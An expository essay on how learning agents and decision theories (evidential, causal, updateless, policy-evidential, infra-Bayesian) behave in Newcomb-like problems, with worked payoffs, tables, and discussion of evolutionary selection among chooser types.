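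A method that compares policies by trial gets the sign of the slope right. Suppose it uses p = 0.4 for one batch of trials and p = 0.6 for another. The batches average 7 and 8, so the slope is 1/0.2 = +5. With about 240 trials in each batch, the difference between the averages is twice its standard error.

This works only if each batch of trials under one policy is much longer than the record the predictor uses. Suppose the predictor relies on a report of the learner's choices over the last 1,000 trials, and the learner switches between 0.4 and 0.6 every ten trials. The report always shows about 0.5, so the box is full half the time under both policies. Trials at 0.4 then average 8 and trials at 0.6 average 7, so the measured slope is −5 again.

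A learner that compares only nearby policies can also miss the best one. If the predictor fills the box with probability p⁴, as in the earlier example, the average reward has a slope of 40p³ − 5, which is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it. A learner that starts at p = 0.4 and follows the true slope ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. A learner whose menu included p = 1 would find the better policy.

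REINFORCE fails in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as learners that average by action, and it succeeds under the same condition. If the predictor foresees the draw with probability λ, REINFORCE's gradient estimate averages 10λ − 5, which is positive when λ is above 1/2. In Death in Damascus with a policy-tracking Death and the asymmetric payoffs, the estimate averages 10 − 15p, where p is now the probability of going to Aleppo. The true slope is twice that, 20 − 30p. Both are zero at p = 2/3, so with small enough steps REINFORCE approaches the best mixture, which an ε-greedy learner never follows.

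### Selection among types

Natural selection can favour a policy without any individual learning, if types that earn more also leave more descendants. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, apply this idea to a population of predictors and a population of people whose choices they predict. Each predictor meets a random member of the other population and can foresee that person's choice by observing their type.

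Albert and Heiner describe two types of chooser in Newcomb's problem. One type takes one box because it accounts for its own predictability when it calculates expected utilities, which they call the Backtracking Principle. The other follows the Disconnection Principle, ignoring its predictability, and takes both boxes. Given that choices are predictable, evolution favours the first type.

Suppose predictors always recognise a player's type, and each player leaves descendants in proportion to its payoff, which is 10 for one-boxers and 5 for two-boxers. The ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers then doubles every generation. If one-boxers start at 1% of the population, they make up about 56% after seven generations and more than 99% after fourteen.

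If predictors knew only the population's share of one-boxers, x, and filled every player's box with probability x, two-boxers would earn 5 more than one-boxers and take over the population. If predictors instead recognise a player's type with probability d and otherwise rely on x, the payoffs are the same as the action values for a predictor that foresees the draw with probability λ, with d in place of λ and x in place of p. One-boxers therefore spread when d is above 1/2.

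Albert and Heiner include a causal analysis to show that their result does not depend on unusual causal assumptions. A causal theorist can accept the result, since a player's type influences both the forecast and the choice. She would agree that being the one-boxing type is advantageous but deny that taking one box is. This distinction would matter to evolution if a third type appeared that looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes. Among one-boxers, it would earn 15 per encounter while they earned 10, and it would spread for as long as predictors couldn't tell the difference. Selection for one-boxing therefore requires that the trait predictors observe stay linked to the choice. A learner whose actual probabilities are visible to the predictor cannot pass as a one-boxer while tending to take both boxes.

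Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation about Newcomb's problem, drew a more general connection between selection and EDT. Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), argues that the correct framework for evolutionary games with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the founding text of EDT. If individuals meet at random, the fitness of a strategy B is its average payoff against the strategies in the population, each weighted by how common it is. If they don't, the weights have to be conditional:

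Fitness(B) = Σ P(Aᵢ | B) × payoff of B against Aᵢ,

where P(Aᵢ | B) is the proportion of B's encounters that are with Aᵢ. This is the formula for evidential expected utility, with strategies in place of actions and states.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player gets 10 points for having a cooperating partner and 5 for defecting, two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn 5 each. If players are paired at random, defectors earn 5 more on average, whatever the share of cooperators. If players instead meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, cooperators earn more on average when r is above 1/2. Relatives might meet often because they live near each other, so r can be high without a predictor.

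Fitness, like a frequency learner's average, does not depend on why the correlation exists. But selection compares types whose offspring inherit their parents' type, and each type's correlations persist into the next generation. Selection is therefore closer to tallying the results of policies than to tallying the results of one learner's actions.

### Both boxes transparent

A policy can also specify different actions for different observations. In Transparent Newcomb, for example, the agent sees whether the second box holds $1,000,000 before choosing. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor fills that box if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, the four deterministic policies have these averages:

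| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Share of days with a full box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 1% | $10,010 |

A learner that scores policies learns to take one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't. A learner that instead keeps separate averages for each observation takes both boxes every day, as EDT and CDT recommend, and averages $11,000. Its estimates are exact after one trial of each action in each situation, because the payoffs are fixed once the contents are known. Neither more data nor a predictor that foresaw its actions would change its choices.

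A learner that scores whole policies can still miss the main drawback of taking both boxes if it sorts its record by what it saw. Suppose it keeps one table of policy averages for days when it saw a full box and another for days when it saw an empty one. In the full-box table, policies that take one box average $1,000,000 and policies that take both average $1,001,000. The table doesn't show that the box is rarely full under policies that take both. To account for this, the learner has to average each policy's results over all days, including those when the box was empty.

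The paper on causal graphs reaches the same conclusion about decision theories. It calls a theory "updateless" if the theory evaluates whole decision rules and does not condition on the current observation, and argues that an agent must do both to act as it would have committed to beforehand. An ordinary evidential or causal theorist would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind if she saw a full box, since this would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. But if she sees the full box without having made that commitment, she takes both boxes.

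Some versions of the problem are inconsistent. If the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, an agent can make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second box is empty and both when it is full. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the second box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the second box empty and the agent takes one. The version above avoids this contradiction because the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, and the contrary policy earns $10,010.

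The updateless forms of EDT and CDT both favour one-boxing here. They disagree about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code, where updateless EDT cooperates and updateless CDT defects. A policy learner could do either, depending on how it tries out its policies. If every change to its policy also changes the twin's, cooperating averages 10 and defecting averages 5, so it cooperates. If an experimenter changes one twin's policy and leaves the other's alone, defecting averages 5 more than cooperating whatever the other twin does, so it defects. The second procedure resembles the experiment the paper proposes for updateless CDT, which is to assign decision rules to agents at random and record how they fare.

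### Evidence from an action or from a whole policy

An evidential theorist who plans several steps ahead must decide what to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines two versions of evidential decision theory for such problems. Action-evidential theory predicts the next observation from the history and the next action. Policy-evidential theory also conditions on everything the agent would do afterwards. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension to these problems, because an intervention on a future action provides no evidence about the present.

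In one of their examples the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor errs 1% of the time, and the agent initially considers a full and an empty box equally likely. Four of the possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
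| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The versions differ in the first two rows. Looking is not evidence about the agent's later choice, so the action-evidential agent expects to find a full box half the time. The policy-evidential agent treats her plan to one-box after looking as evidence, so she expects a full box with probability 0.99. But she cannot carry out that plan, because she knows she will prefer to take both boxes once she has seen inside the opaque one. Everitt and colleagues accept only plans that the agent would still want to follow later, so both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look and take one box. Policy-evidential theory is not updateless, since it conditions on past observations as well as on future choices.

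A learner that keeps separate averages for each observation would take both boxes after looking. If the predictor foresaw this, the learner would average $11,000 on the days when it looked, not the $501,000 that action-evidential theory assigns to the plan. The payoffs it records depend on its whole policy, even though it compares only actions. If the learner credited the final payoff to the decision to look, it would learn not to look.

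A CDT agent is indifferent about looking, but she would pay to change her later behaviour. In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. If she can sign before the forecast, then under CDT signing and then one-boxing is worth $700,000, while refusing and then two-boxing is worth $501,000. Both evidential versions refuse the contract because they would take one box anyway.

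Conditioning on a whole policy can also make an agent complacent. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half of all agents have it, and leaving it untreated lowers their utility by 10. Seeing a doctor removes the parasite but lowers utility by 4. An untreated agent may meet a kitten, which infected agents pet 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Under action-evidential theory, staying untreated and not petting has an expected utility of about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor. Under policy-evidential theory, the same plan has an expected utility of about −3.5, because the agent treats her resolve not to pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy, so she stays at home.

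A learner that tried both plans, with a one-half chance of infection on each trial, would see the doctor. Refusing to pet kittens would not make it healthier, so staying untreated would average −5. As in the chocolate case, the correlation disappears from the record once the hidden condition no longer influences the learner's choices. Policy-evidential theory keeps that correlation if its probabilities are taken from other people's behaviour.

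### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* puts an agent that compares policies into a simulated Newcomb problem. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to uncertainty that some AI alignment researchers developed for agents whose models cannot fully describe their environment. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst, then picks the policy with the best worst case.

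This is the earlier experiment with payoffs of 10 and 1, in which the predictor reads the policy with accuracy α. The agent considers a grid of values for p, calculates the expected reward of each, picks the best and draws an action from it. The program then passes both the policy and the action to the environment. The policy's average reward is

10 × [(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which has a slope of 20α − 11 in p. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. At α = 0.5, they earn 5 and 6. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the right point, α = 0.55. REINFORCE's estimate for this problem would average −1 at every α, so training by that rule would lead to two-boxing even against a perfect reader of policies.

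The paper reports no simulations of rival agents in this experiment. It argues instead that a causal agent would take both boxes, and that an evidential agent would take one without modelling the causal structure correctly. The claim about the evidential agent holds only if the agent is choosing a policy or is unsure enough which policy it follows, because the predictor knows nothing about the draw of an action from the policy.

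As the paper acknowledges, the infra-Bayesian agent has nothing to learn in this experiment because it already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any agent that maximised expected reward over the same grid would therefore make the same choices as this one, which judges policies by their worst case. According to the paper, the approach also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game. The paper's experiment on learning uses slot machines that may hide a disastrous loss and does not involve a predictor.

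The program handles only single decisions with a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Extending it to decisions with several steps is future work. Searching over whole policies takes much more computation in that setting, because an agent with two actions in each of n distinguishable situations has 2ⁿ deterministic policies. The transparent Newcomb problem has two situations and therefore four policies, but thirty situations give more than a billion. With thirty situations, a learner that keeps an average for each action in each situation would need only sixty numbers.
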